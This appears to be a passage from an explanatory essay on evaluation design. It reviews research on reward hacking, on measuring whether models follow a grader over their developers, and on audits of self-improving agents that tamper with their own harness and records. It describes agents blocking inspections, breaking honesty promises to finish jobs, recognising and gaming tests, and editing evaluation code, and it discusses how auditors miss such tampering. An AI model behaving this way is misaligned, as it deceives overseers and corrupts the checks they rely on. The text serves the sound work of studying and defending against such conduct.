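A designer who tested only agents that had not checked their work would approve the last three rules, even though two of them still reward an agent for hiding a fault.

The designer should also measure the quality of the work separately from the score, because hacking can disappear without the quality fully recovering. Wong and colleagues trained models with and without each loophole. When the models wrote biographies without the loophole, the evaluators could confirm 49% of the facts in an average biography, compared with 11% with the loophole and no monitor. The best judge suppressed hacking completely by the researchers' definition, but the figure recovered only to 32%.

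This check can miss any form of interference that the designer doesn't know about. If the agent can use it in both versions, the scores will be the same and the rule will seem to work. The designer can also miss a difference by chance if they train too few models. On the easier programming problems, where six runs in ten ended in hacking, a designer who trained one model would have had a 40% chance of seeing no hacking, compared with about 6% for three models.

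The agent may also interfere with the comparison. If it can change the recorded scores, it can make the two versions look alike, so the designer has to compute the scores where the agent can't reach them. An agent that recognises the check could refrain from blocking until the check is over.

### Varying what the model believes its grader wants

An agent can pass the first check and still allow inspections only because it expects a lower score for blocking them, and a rule against benefiting from obstruction requires no more than that. But the agent acts on its beliefs about the rule, which may be wrong. Suppose the evaluators treat blocked inspections as failed and catch half of the agents that block them, which is enough to deter an agent that has not checked its work. If that agent believes they catch only a fifth, it will block the inspection because it expects 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 7 from doing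 so.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure how far a model's conduct depends on such beliefs. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who prefer the opposite. The other set reverses the two. The researchers then give both copies the same task and calculate

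gap = *R*(grader for, developers against) − *R*(grader against, developers for),

where *R* is the rate of the behaviour in each copy. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader.

The method needs opposed beliefs because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and so adopt the style for a good reason. The researchers found this problem in early trials. They tested the final method on three versions of an open-weight model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. On a set of short coding tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

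They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model must either keep a promise of honesty to its supervisor or break it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished jobs, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Training an open-weight model to hack its rewards had a similar effect, raising the average gap from 33 to 86 points.

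A designer could use the same method on inspections, with two copies of the agent. One copy would learn that its grader scores uninspected jobs higher while its developers want every job inspected, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy blocks inspections far more often, the agent's cooperation depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. The designer should then expect the agent to block inspections wherever it thinks nobody is scoring them.

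A small gap is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, since a model may think about graders while coding and ignore them in conversation. A model also may not recall the new belief during the task, and in some of their environments models rarely did. An agent that blocks inspections for its own purposes, whatever the grader wants, would show no gap.

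This check can also fail if the model recognises it as a test. The researchers train the beliefs into the model partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In some of their examples, models recognised the conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users, in one case because the model expected graders to reward that choice. A model that cares only about its grade can therefore pass a check meant to detect this.

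### Auditing changes that persist between tasks

Both checks so far examine the agent as it is at the time of the test. Some agents can change the code and records they will use later, so interference on one task may affect the evaluation of the next. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such changes in agents that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the program that runs a language model, gives it tools and records its results. After each round of changes, these systems test the new version and keep it if it does well. They can therefore keep a version that inflates its own test result but is no better than the last.

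The researchers audited published records from four self-improving systems and from a fifth whose agents modify their shared workspace. They found tampering in all five.

| System | Rounds of changes with at least one finding |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

Wang and colleagues count a change as tampering if it breaks one of seven obligations, for example that a record must match the result it describes. An agent can therefore be found to have tampered without meaning to cheat, or even without benefiting. This definition is broader than obstruction in the legal sense, and some findings may be closer to careless programming.

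Many changes lasted in DGM and HyperAgents, where some from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The final agents had an average of 3.5 findings in DGM and 5.2 in HyperAgents. In HyperAgents, 59% of all findings concerned the code that evaluates new versions. An audit of the final round alone would not have examined the earlier changes that made that round's test results unreliable.

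Conversation history, like code, can carry the influence of a cheat into later tasks. After agents had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, Vaid gave them a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An audit should therefore cover conversation history as well as files, and starting a new conversation for each task may remove much of the effect.

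The audit misses some tampering because the auditor is itself a language model. To measure its accuracy, the researchers planted tampering in real code changes, next to harmless edits that served the same apparent purpose. The auditor they chose, GPT 5.6 Luna, found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If an agent tampered five times and the auditor found each instance independently at that rate, it would have only a 24% chance of finding all five. If one edit in twenty were tampering, fewer than two in five flags would be correct at these error rates, although ordinary edits may be easier to clear than the harmless ones in the test.

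A detection rate of 74.9% is just below what a rule that only takes back the gain needs in the running example. GPT 5.6 Sol, which found the most planted tampering, reached 86.7%, but one run of the test cost about $244 instead of $8. Even that rate would not deter an agent that knows of a fault. To deter such an agent, the evaluators need to catch more than 90% of the agents that block inspections and treat those inspections as failed.

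An agent that can edit its own records can also interfere with the audit. In DGM, 30% of the findings concerned the parts of the harness that record versions and results, which an auditor relies on to trace a change. Incomplete records also hinder an audit, even if nobody has tampered with them. The published material from ADAS did not show which version came from which, so the researchers could not tell how long its changes had lasted. The safest arrangement is to save every version and its test results where the agent can read but not change them, and to rerun the first check on an earlier version whenever the audit finds a change to the evaluation code.
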